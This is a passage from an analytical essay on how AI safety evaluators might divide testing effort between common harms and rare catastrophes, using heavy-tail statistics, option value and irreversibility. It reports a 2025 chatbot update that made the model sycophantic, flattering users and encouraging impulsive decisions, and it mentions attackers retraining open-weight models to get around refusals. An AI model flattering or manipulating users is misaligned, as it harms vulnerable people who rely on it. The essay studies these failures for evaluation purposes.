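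Timing matters for the same reason. Some evaluators told Axios that outside testing should happen during a model's training rather than right before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, said public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. A developer who learns of a danger during training also has more options than one who has already announced a release date.

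*From More to Better* (2026) notes that whether a weakness should block a release depends on how often users encounter it and how serious its consequences are, and that a rare but damaging failure can justify blocking one even when average quality has improved.

### A ranking of missing benchmarks

In November 2024 a group of researchers posted a ranking on the forum LessWrong of the risks that would most need new benchmarks in 2025. They started from a table by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organization, which gave each risk a rough probability and a severity score for a typical case. They then scored how well existing methods could identify AI systems that pose the risk, from 0 to 10, and calculated

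need for a new benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − coverage)

The full ranking covers more than 30 risks. Six of them show how it works:

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized echo chambers | 75% | 30 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 65% | 20 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 3 | 112 |
| Gradual loss of human control | 60% | 50 | 7 | 90 |
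| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 8 | 45 |
| AI that causes suffering on a massive scale | 5% | 200 | 6 | 40 |

Echo chambers and weapons of mass destruction have the same expected severity, 22.5. Echo chambers rank five times as high only because the researchers gave them a coverage score of 0 and gave the weapons an 8. The 8 refers to a single benchmark, WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge cannot show whether a novice could build anything with a model's help. With a coverage score of 3, weapons of mass destruction would score 157.5 and rank above concentration of power.

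All three inputs are judgements, and the researchers call their own scores for existing methods subjective. The severity scores are in points rather than deaths or dollars, so it is hard to check whether mass suffering should count ten times or a million times as much as civilian casualties from autonomous weapons.

Multiplying expected harm by the gap in coverage is better than using expected harm alone, because it gives less weight to risks that existing tests already detect. But a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that additional evaluation would prevent more harm. The formula is based on the assumptions that a new benchmark could close any gap and that closing it would eliminate the risk. The researchers list the concentration of power as "unassessable" with current methods, which gives it the highest possible multiplier. They propose an index of how many companies build the best models,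 but the index would reduce the concentration only if someone able to act on it did so.

### Harms that others already cover

An evaluator should count only the harm that would remain after everyone else has acted. This leads to an objection to putting most of the effort into common harms. Users complain about common faults and firms lose money from them, so firms have reason to find and fix them without any safety evaluation. In Zhang and Esposito's model, each failure costs the firm something, and some of the users who experience one complain. At the firm they studied, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, while the evaluators' scores for the system improved.

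The objection can change the split considerably. In the invented example, if complaints and lost sales already averted 80% of the harm in the common category, 200 expected deaths would remain. With k at 0.1 and 1, the common category would still get most of the effort, but its best share would fall from 9.1 units to about 7.6, and the other category's would rise from 0.9 to about 2.4.

An 80% reduction is plausible for faults that users notice and resent, such as code that does not run. It is much less plausible for bad replies to people in distress, who may not recognize a bad reply or may be in no state to report it. Zhang and Esposito themselves treat complaints as a selective signal, because only some users who experience a failure complain and that share can change. A very common harm can therefore go largely unreported.

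The objection is more convincing about catastrophes. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon has no reason to complain, and most of the victims would never have been the developer's customers. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it would bear only a small part of the cost of a million deaths. Its commercial incentive to prevent them is therefore too weak, although regulation and concern for its reputation strengthen it. Public evaluators can partly make up for this. AISI lists the absence of conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to evaluate, as one advantage of government testing. But when governments and developers work on reducing the risk of biological weapons, they also leave less harm for the next evaluator to avert, so the objection favors catastrophes only to the extent that others neglect them.

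## Heavy-tailed severity and very small probabilities

The calculations so far treated the average severity of a harm as known. Evaluators can often estimate it from past events, but if severity is heavy-tailed, the record may contain none of the largest events. An evaluator who relies on that record may put too little effort into evaluating the risk of catastrophes.

### The Pareto tail

The simplest heavy tail bears the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If m is the size of the smallest event that counts, the probability that an event is larger than x is

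P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. If α = 2, events above ten times a given size are 1/100 as common as events above that size, and if α = 1 they are 1/10 as common, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Statisticians usually fit the formula only above some threshold, because small events often follow a different pattern.

When α is above 1, the average size of an event is αm/(α − 1). To find out how much of the harm comes from the worst events, let t be the size that only a fraction q of events exceeds. Solving (m/t)^α = q gives t = m × q^(−1/α). The events above t also follow a Pareto distribution, with t in place of m, so their average is t/m times the overall average. Their share of all harm is therefore

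q × t/m = q^(1 − 1/α)

| α | Average event, as a multiple of the smallest | Share of harm from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% |
| 1 or less | infinite | undefined |

At α = 1, each doubling of size halves the probability. Events that kill between 1,000 and 2,000 people then add as much to the expected harm as events that kill between one and two million. Since the formula sets no upper limit on size, these equal contributions add up to an infinite mean. When α is below 1, the larger events contribute more than the smaller ones.

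Past averages usually understate the risk even when the mean is finite. Suppose that every attack of some kind kills at least one person and that α is 1.1, so the true average is 11 deaths. In half of records of 100 attacks, no attack kills more than 92 people, and the average in those records is about four deaths. A few other records contain an enormous attack and overshoot the true average, but an evaluator has just one record, and its average will probably be too low. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) makes this argument about pandemics, where the mean can be so far into the tail that observers almost never see it.

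### Terrorist attacks

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) examined 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The average attack killed about four people, while the attack on New York City on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, they report a probability density exponent of 2.38. α is one less than this, or about 1.4. At that value, the worst 1% of these attacks would cause about 27% of the deaths.

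In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) later analyzed 13,274 deadly attacks to see whether the New York attack was a freak event. They removed it from the data and fitted several kinds of tail to the rest, in which the largest attack caused about 500 deaths. A Pareto tail gave a 30% to 35% chance of at least one attack as large as the New York attack between 1968 and 2007. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, gave 11%. Statistical tests could not show which tail was right, but under all of them an attack several times as large as any other was a realistic possibility.

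Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 ranged from 4% to 94% and depended more on the number of attacks than on the choice of tail. With a Pareto tail, the chance of another attack on that scale was 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% with 2,000 and 94% with 10,000. An AI model that helped more people carry out ordinary attacks could therefore raise the chance of a catastrophe, even if it made no single attack worse.

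### Epidemics

The evidence for a heavy tail is even stronger for epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, their estimate corresponds to an α of 0.62, which would make the mean infinite.

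The mean number of deaths from an epidemic cannot be infinite, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb allow for this with a transformation that leaves ordinary epidemics almost unchanged but stretches the scale near the limit of 7.7 billion deaths, the world population in 2020. They fit the tail on the stretched scale and convert the result back to deaths. This gives an estimated average of 7 million deaths per epidemic, about 1.4 times the historical average. The correction is substantial, but on its own it would not reverse the ranking of two harm categories whose expected harms differ by a factor of ten.

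Only about 25 of the 72 epidemics were above the threshold, so the exponent is very uncertain. An α of exactly 1 is little more than one standard error from the estimate. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, shows that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits the same data. He simulated 72 epidemics from it and got nearly the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite mean. The fitted exponent also keeps rising as the threshold rises, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

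Corral is right that the data do not establish an infinite mean, but the log-normal distribution he proposes hardly makes the past average more trustworthy. With the parameters he reports, and with deaths capped at 7.7 billion, its mean is about 14 million deaths per epidemic, twice Cirillo and Taleb's estimate and almost three times the historical average. Past epidemics understate the average under both distributions, and this matters more to an evaluator than the choice between them.

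### Data breaches and AI incidents

Data breaches are closer to the harms that AI evaluators deal with, and the records are better. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 losses of personal data, mostly in the United States. For breaches that exposed more than about 70,000 people's data, they estimated α at 0.7 ± 0.1. With an exponent that low, the total number of people exposed grows faster than the number of breaches, because a longer record is more likely to include a very large breach. Twice as many breaches would typically expose about 2.7 times as many people.

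Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, studied 2,253 American data breaches from 2005 to 2015. They found that a log-normal distribution fitted the sizes and that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent. They attributed reports of alarming growth to the ordinary variation of a heavy-tailed quantity. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), which uses later data, finds that the largest hacks had been growing, although other kinds of breach had not. It also finds that a log-normal tail and a Pareto tail with an upper limit fit equally well.

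Edwards and colleagues suggest that it might make more sense to address smaller breaches, which are almost certain to happen, than the very large ones that make headlines, but their forecasts only weakly support this. They estimate a 53.6% chance of a malicious breach of at least 10 million records in the following year. If breaches occur independently, their probabilities imply fewer than one such breach a year on average, but these breaches would expose at least 23 million records a year. Breaches of between one and ten million records would happen roughly four times a year and expose 7 to 24 million records in total. The smaller breaches would deserve priority if they were easier to prevent, but not just because they are more frequent.

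The exponent also depends on the unit of severity. Edwards and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a breach grows with roughly the 0.76th power of the number of records. If that is right, an α of 0.7 for records becomes about 0.92 for dollars. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found that losses had a heavy tail but a finite mean, which is a condition for insuring them.

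No comparable record of harms from AI exists yet. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents in a public database on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. It can show which types of reported harm have reached the higher levels, and how often, but it can't be used to estimate a tail exponent because the levels don't measure the size of a harm. People submit the reports voluntarily, and spectacular incidents are probably more likely to enter the database than mild ones, which would make the tail look heavier than it is. The tracker also rates each incident on its own, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

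### Attacks with a model's help

None of these records contains a mass-casualty attack carried out with an AI model's help. An evaluator could assume that such attacks will follow the same tail as terrorist attacks in general, but the resulting estimate would be fragile. Clauset and Woodard's middle scenario has 2,000 deadly attacks a year, of which about 8% kill at least ten people. If α is 1.4 throughout the tail, the probability of an attack that kills more than a million people is about 1 in 60,000 per year. It is about 1 in 19,000 if α is 1.3 and about 1 in 190,000 if α is 1.5, and both values are within the margin of error that Clauset and Woodard give. The calculation also extends the curve to attacks more than 300 times as deadly as any in the data.

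AI could change the shape of the tail too. Clauset and Woodard assume that the process behind the attacks stays the same, though they acknowledge that technology probably affects the severity of attacks. If most attacks stay small because attackers lack skill, a model that supplies the skill would make the tail heavier. But if the model mainly helps incompetent attackers carry out small attacks, the number of attacks would rise and the tail might become lighter. Past data cannot show which would happen, and they give mixed evidence about biological weapons. Attacks with unconventional weapons have had a heavier tail than attacks with guns and explosives, but Clauset and Woodard point out that chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, which has outweighed the heavier tail.

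The argument from heavy tails is therefore a strong reason not to conclude that catastrophes add little to total harm just because none has been recorded. It is much less useful for estimating how much they add.

### Heavy tails in common faults

Harms that people don't call catastrophic can also have heavy tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) compares companies' financial losses from different kinds of cyber incident. Errors in configuring or installing software were among the kinds with the highest average loss, above malicious data breaches. A single mundane error of this kind can affect every customer of a large company.

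Chatbots have the same weakness, because all users of a version share its faults. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy.

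The invented example assumed that the million bad replies a year to people in distress were independent, which kept deaths between 900 and 1,100 in almost every year. A shared fault, such as an update that raises the rate of bad replies from 10% to 30%, breaks this assumption. If the developer withdraws the update after four days, it causes about 22,000 additional bad replies and 22 additional deaths. If nobody notices for a year, it causes 2,000 additional deaths. Severity depends almost entirely on how long the fault lasts, so a developer can limit the tail by testing every update and watching real use closely. With a biological attack, by contrast, the damage may be impossible to limit by the time anyone notices the failure.

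Averages can also hide severe failures within a category. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and had other models score the harm in each reply. Their figures imply that the worst 5% of replies made up about half of the total score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that developers should compare models by their worst replies, because models with similar averages can differ greatly in their worst replies. Their main table gives this little support, since ranking the 11 models by average score or by worst replies produces the same order, except that two adjacent models swap places. The scores rate the text of the replies and do not measure harm to real people.

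### Uncertainty about the probability

So far the uncertainty concerned the severity of an event. The probability can be uncertain in the same lopsided way. In the invented example, the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people was 1 in 10,000, which made 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose the evaluator now thinks there is a 10% chance that this estimate is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The expected harm becomes

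0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090 deaths a year

The rare category's total now exceeds the common category's 1,000 deaths, although the evaluator still thinks that 1 in 10,000 is most likely right. More than nine tenths of the new total comes from the possibility the evaluator considers improbable. If evaluation effort is as effective as in the first row of the earlier table of splits (k = 0.1 for the common category and 1 for the rare one), the best split of ten units changes from 9.1 for the common category and 0.9 for the rare one to about 6.9 and 3.1.

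An evaluator who reports only a best guess loses this information. Expected harm depends on the mean of the possible probabilities, and high values raise the mean much more than low values reduce it. If there had instead been a 10% chance that the true figure was 1 in a million, expected deaths would have fallen only from 100 to about 90.

It can also be worth spending effort on estimating the probability more accurately. If the evaluator could find out which figure was right, the best split would be 9.1 and 0.9 units of testing in one case and about 4.9 and 5.1 in the other. Knowing the right figure before dividing the effort would avert about 84 more deaths a year on average, whereas an eleventh unit of testing would avert about 48. For a biological attack, this research might mean studying how often people have tried to make biological weapons and why they failed, which would involve no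 AI model.

### Pascal's mugging

A small chance of a very large harm can dominate a calculation of expected harm, and some philosophers see this as a reason to distrust the method. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 under the name "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability the victim gives it, the stranger can name a number of deaths large enough that paying seems to minimize expected harm. Evaluators who accept this reasoning would have to devote all their effort to whichever scenario someone claimed would do the most harm.

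Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. People live only once, so someone who always maximizes expected value can end up poor and near death after paying for long shots that never succeed. Monton lets each person choose a threshold within reason, and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a much higher threshold, 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, and Buffon observed that people of that age do not worry about this risk.

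Whether a risk falls below a probability threshold depends on the period over which it is measured. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, notes that the 11% to 35% chance of a very large attack over 40 years sounds ominous, but is equivalent to a seemingly harmless chance of about 1 in 100,000 per day. Buffon's threshold would exclude this risk when it is measured per day and include it when it is measured over 40 years. An evaluator could also push any category below the threshold by dividing it into enough narrow scenarios.

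Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that people should not ignore small probabilities, even though the consequences are hard to accept. Suppose one project is certain to save 1,000 lives, and a second has a 99% chance of saving a million. The second seems better. A third has 99% of the second's chance of success but would save a thousand times as many lives, and it seems better still. After about 2,060 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. Anyone who prefers the first project to the last must either hold that at some step a tiny loss of probability outweighs any gain in lives, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson also shows that people who reject his conclusion can be forced to let their choices depend on distant events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient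 Egypt.

Wilkinson's argument is a serious obstacle to any rule that ignores small probabilities. It is less useful for allocating evaluation effort, because it doesn't address how probable a given catastrophe is. A claim of greater harm should often get a lower probability. If the probability falls faster than the harm grows, as in a Pareto tail with α above 1, larger threats add less to the expected harm, and the mugger gains nothing by threatening more.

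The size of the human population also limits how much very small probabilities can matter. With about eight billion people alive, a category of harm needs a yearly probability of at least 1 in 80 million to reach 100 expected deaths a year. This limit disappears if the evaluator also counts the people who would never be born because of extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. On that figure, a 1 in 100 trillion chance of extinction would also equal 100 expected deaths, and the division of effort would depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate.

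The probabilities in most disputes about AI evaluation are far from these extremes. Monton's threshold would not exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or even one of 1 in a billion. People who dismiss biological attacks as Pascal's mugging are therefore making a different claim, that the published probabilities are unfounded.

### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended that claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use the record of similar past events, but no suitable record exists for human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed in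 numbers. They add that nobody can check whether forecasters are good at judging such events, because a forecaster's record on common events does not show whether 1% should have been 0.01%. They prefer policies that would be useful whether the risk is high or low.

This criticism is convincing about precise figures for extinction. It is weaker against rough estimates for narrower events, since some steps towards a biological attack have historical precedents or can be studied by experiment. Evaluators also cannot avoid the question by declining to give a number, because any division of effort implies one. In the invented example, giving each category five of the ten units implies that the yearly chance of an attack is about 1 in 110. Someone who finds that figure absurd has a reason to change the split. This argument does not make the estimates more reliable, but an evaluator who ignores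 them still relies on an estimate that nobody has examined.

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on individual judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions about world events. They made forecasts, debated them in teams for several months and could revise them. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.4%. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged during the debate.

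These figures are lower than the 21.5% that experts in the Delphi study gave for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within only five years, but different definitions of catastrophe could account for much of the gap. The Delphi study's catastrophic level began at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, while the tournament required the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. If the 21.5% referred only to deaths and the tail were as heavy as Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics, a disaster with at least 800 million deaths would be about 1/63 as likely as one with at least a million. Its probability would be 0.3% in five years and about 5% by 2100, which is between the tournament's two medians. With the exponent for terrorist attacks, the probability by 2100 would be far below both medians.

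It is unclear which group deserves more trust. Experts who have chosen to work on a risk may be inclined to think it large. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and their record on AI is poor. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Underestimating capabilities weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe, though it does not prove that those estimates were too low.

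### When a remote possibility becomes a test result

Part of an estimate can change from a guess to a measurement within a few months, as happened with cyberattacks in 2026. AISI tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much better protected network with no deliberate weaknesses. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both OpenAI models broke into this network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

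*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. AISI's published projections had also been too slow. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then outpaced the projections again.

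The test measured what the models could do under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits that AISI acknowledged. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and most real organizations have larger and messier networks that rely on cloud services. The results therefore do not show how often criminals will get such help from a model in public use, or how much damage they will do with it.

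Even so, the results remove one of the largest uncertainties from the estimate. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and later assigned it to GPT-6.2 Astra at release. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both models. An evaluator who had put the chance of such a model appearing in 2026 at 1% would have had to raise that part of the estimate a hundredfold within the year. Repeating the test on these two models would now add little information, so further effort would probably be more useful for testing their safeguards or for testing the models on a network with active defenders.

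## Irreversible harm

The third reason people give for putting extra evaluation effort into rare catastrophes is that some harms are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo or repair them once they have happened. An evaluator who can't tell how likely a catastrophe is may prefer to wait until researchers know more, but waiting is riskier if nobody can repair the damage later.

### Victims, societies and developers

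Whether a harm is reversible depends on who has to recover from it. Death and some injuries are irreversible for the victim, but a society can lose many members and still recover. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, make a similar distinction about animals. A species survives the death of one animal as long as others can breed, but the death of the last mating pair also destroys the genetic information needed to bring the species back.

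A separate question is whether the developer can still withdraw or repair the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers, including monitoring use, revoking access, updating safeguards and shutting the model down. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it loses all these powers over downloaded copies. Bengio and colleagues note that people can still get a withdrawn model if others have stored it or posted it elsewhere. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The accompanying *gpt-oss model card* warns that attackers could retrain the models to get around refusals and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

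Publishing a model's weights is irreversible even if no harm follows. If a developer can shut down a model at any time, doing so still cannot undo a death the model may already have contributed to.

### The value of keeping an option open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), showed that a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits can make an irreversible step look better than it is. Claude Henry showed the same in a separate paper that year. In Arrow and Fisher's example, an authority must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers before it knows how much people will value the forest later. If it preserves the forest, it can still allow logging once it knows more, but it cannot undo logging it has already allowed.

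Fisher and Krutilla present the argument with two periods. Let K be the second-period benefit of continuing to hold back, and G the second-period benefit of going ahead at that point. Someone who will know both by then can choose the larger. Someone who learns nothing has to choose by their expected values. The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(K, G)] − max(E[K], E[G])

Here E is the expected value. The option value is never negative, because a person with more information can always make the choice they would have made without it.

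Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publication would save 20 lives a year, because hospitals could run the model on their own computers. But there is a 10% chance that the model gives effective help with biological weapons, in which case publication would lead to 150 expected deaths a year. The expected harm is therefore 15 deaths a year, and the expected net benefit of publication is five lives saved a year. Research will show within a year whether the model is dangerous.

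| Choice | Net lives saved, year 1 | Net lives saved, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait a year and publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Host the model for a year, then continue only if it is safe | 5 | 18 | 23 |

A developer that considers only expected harm publishes at once, although waiting for the research would save eight more lives. The option value is 13 lives, the difference between waiting with the research and waiting without it. The last row assumes that a hosted model does as much good and harm as a published one. Hosting then gives the best result because the developer can still withdraw the model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, describes a similar option, a limited trial that provides experience without full commitment.

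Publishing at once can be better than waiting. If the chance of danger were 5%, publishing at once would save 25 lives and waiting for the research only 19. Fisher and Krutilla also assume that the information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* studies the opposite case, in which only the irreversible step brings new information. If publishing the model were the only way to find out whether it was dangerous, publishing would save ten lives and waiting five. A test before release is valuable because it can show whether the model is dangerous without anyone publishing it.

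The argument doesn't depend on the kind of harm. The option value would still be 13 lives if the 10% chance were of the same number of deaths from bad replies to people in distress. It would be zero if the developer already knew that publication would cause exactly 15 deaths a year, because there would be nothing left to learn. Option value is therefore a reason to put more evaluation effort into harms that are uncertain and that research can clarify before release. Rare catastrophes are usually more uncertain than common harms, but some of that uncertainty may be impossible to resolve in time.

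### Correcting a fault after release

Developers can correct many common faults after release, which is a reason to test for them less beforehand. In the invented example, bad replies to people in distress cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and help with biological weapons causes 100. Suppose monitoring finds the fault behind the bad replies and the developer fixes it within a month. Testing before release can then avert at most about 83 deaths from that fault. If monitoring does nothing to prevent a biological attack, testing before release can avert up to 100 deaths from biological weapons, so that category now ranks first. It ranks first whenever the developer fixes the common fault in less than about 36 days.

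The best division of ten units of testing before release changes too. Where testing yields benefits more slowly in the common category (k = 0.1, against 1 in the rare category), the common category's share falls from 9.1 units to 6.8, and the rare category's rises from 0.9 to 3.2. Where testing yields benefits equally slowly in both (k = 0.1), the common category's share falls from all ten units to 4.1.

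This calculation assumes that the fault does not return. If the developer released a new version every three months and each had a similar fault for a month, the deaths would add up to 333 a year. The calculation also leaves out the evaluation effort that monitoring takes. Some of the effort saved before release has to go into monitoring the same common harm afterwards.

The assumption that monitoring cannot help against a biological attack is more doubtful. The invented model gives real help with such weapons in 100 conversations a year, and a developer that hosts the model might notice one of them long before anyone was ready to attack. If the developer found and fixed this fault within a month too, testing before release could avert only about eight deaths in the rare category, and the common category would again rank ten times as high. The fault would be hard to find, since only 1,000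 of the 10 billion conversations concern biological weapons, but the rare category's advantage then comes from this difficulty rather than from the size of an attack.

Publishing the weights removes most of the developer's ability to correct either fault, because it can't make anyone adopt a corrected version. Ordinary users may well switch, but an attacker has a strong reason to keep the faulty version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer also loses the ability to trace misuse to its source. Developers therefore have reason to test more for both categories before publication, especially for deliberate misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that one of the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test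 of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk.

### A common fault that took longer to fix

A fix can take more than a month even when the developer knows about the fault. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. On 26 August, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) also reported this. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update meant to improve replies to people in distress came on 3 October, 38 days after that acknowledgement.

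At the invented chatbot's rate, a fault would cause about 104 deaths in 38 days, slightly more than the 100 that testing could avert in the rare category. The true delay was longer, because the fault existed before OpenAI acknowledged it. The repair was also incomplete, as OpenAI estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. If deaths fell by the same proportion, about 280 to 420 of the 1,000 would still occur in the first year, and better testing before release might have averted some of them. In 2026 OpenAI still described recognising risks that emerge only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

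Testing before release might have revealed part of the problem. On OpenAI's new tests for emotional dependency, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 50% to 97% with the update, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A developer that saw its model fail half of such tests would have had a clear warning. But according to the addendum, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and tests written without that experience might have missed some of those cases.

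OpenAI corrected the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days because it could go back to an earlier version. Correcting how its models handled long conversations with people in distress took much longer, since no earlier version handled them well enough. An evaluator should therefore expect a quick correction mainly for faults that a new version introduces.

### Whether everything is irreversible

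The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working cannot get that afternoon back. A permanent loss is also not necessarily important. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but that does not justify special precautions to protect wisdom teeth.

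Fisher and Krutilla reply that people can make up for the effects of some decisions but not others. A manufacturer that produces too much this month can produce less next month, but one that builds too large a factory cannot easily recover the money. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to undo them and whether anything can replace what people have lost. On these accounts, the concept survives Sunstein's objection but has no sharp boundary that would put every irreversible harm ahead of every reversible one.

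Suicide is a hard case for the argument that common harms need less testing because their causes can be fixed. A developer that repairs the fault within a month does nothing for the 83 people who have already died, and their deaths are as irreversible as deaths in a biological attack. An evaluator who measures severity in deaths has already counted this irreversibility, and would count it twice by giving attacks extra weight for being irreversible. Sunstein similarly writes that when pollution kills people, irreversibility is "simply an aspect of seriousness".

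Precautions can also do irreversible harm. Sunstein gives the example of countries that burn less fossil fuel to slow climate change and come to rely more on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. The filter against biological misuse in the earlier example also blocked medical answers that would have saved 30 lives a year, and those deaths would be permanent too. To give priority to preventing one of these losses, an evaluator needs to show that it is larger, more likely or harder to correct than the other.

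### Harms that build up slowly

The harms that are hard for a whole society to undo are not always the ones that kill the most people at once. An attack that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive and most of the knowledge and institutions needed for recovery intact. The country attacked might lose a much larger share of its people and institutions. Human extinction would leave nobody to recover, and a dictatorship that controlled every means of resistance might last a very long time.

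Everyday use of AI could also do lasting damage. A doctor who has forgotten how to read X-rays without a model can relearn it from colleagues, but if no colleague remembers either, the profession may need decades to rebuild the skill. Fisher and Krutilla compare the loss of dying arts and crafts to the extinction of species for this reason. People who have learned from fakes to distrust genuine recordings may keep distrusting them after the fakes disappear. If a hiring model has rejected applicants from one group for years, correcting it does not give them the experience and income they missed, and later employers may hold the gaps in their work history against them. Such harms could be as hard to undo as the damage from an attack, whether or not they add up to a catastrophe.

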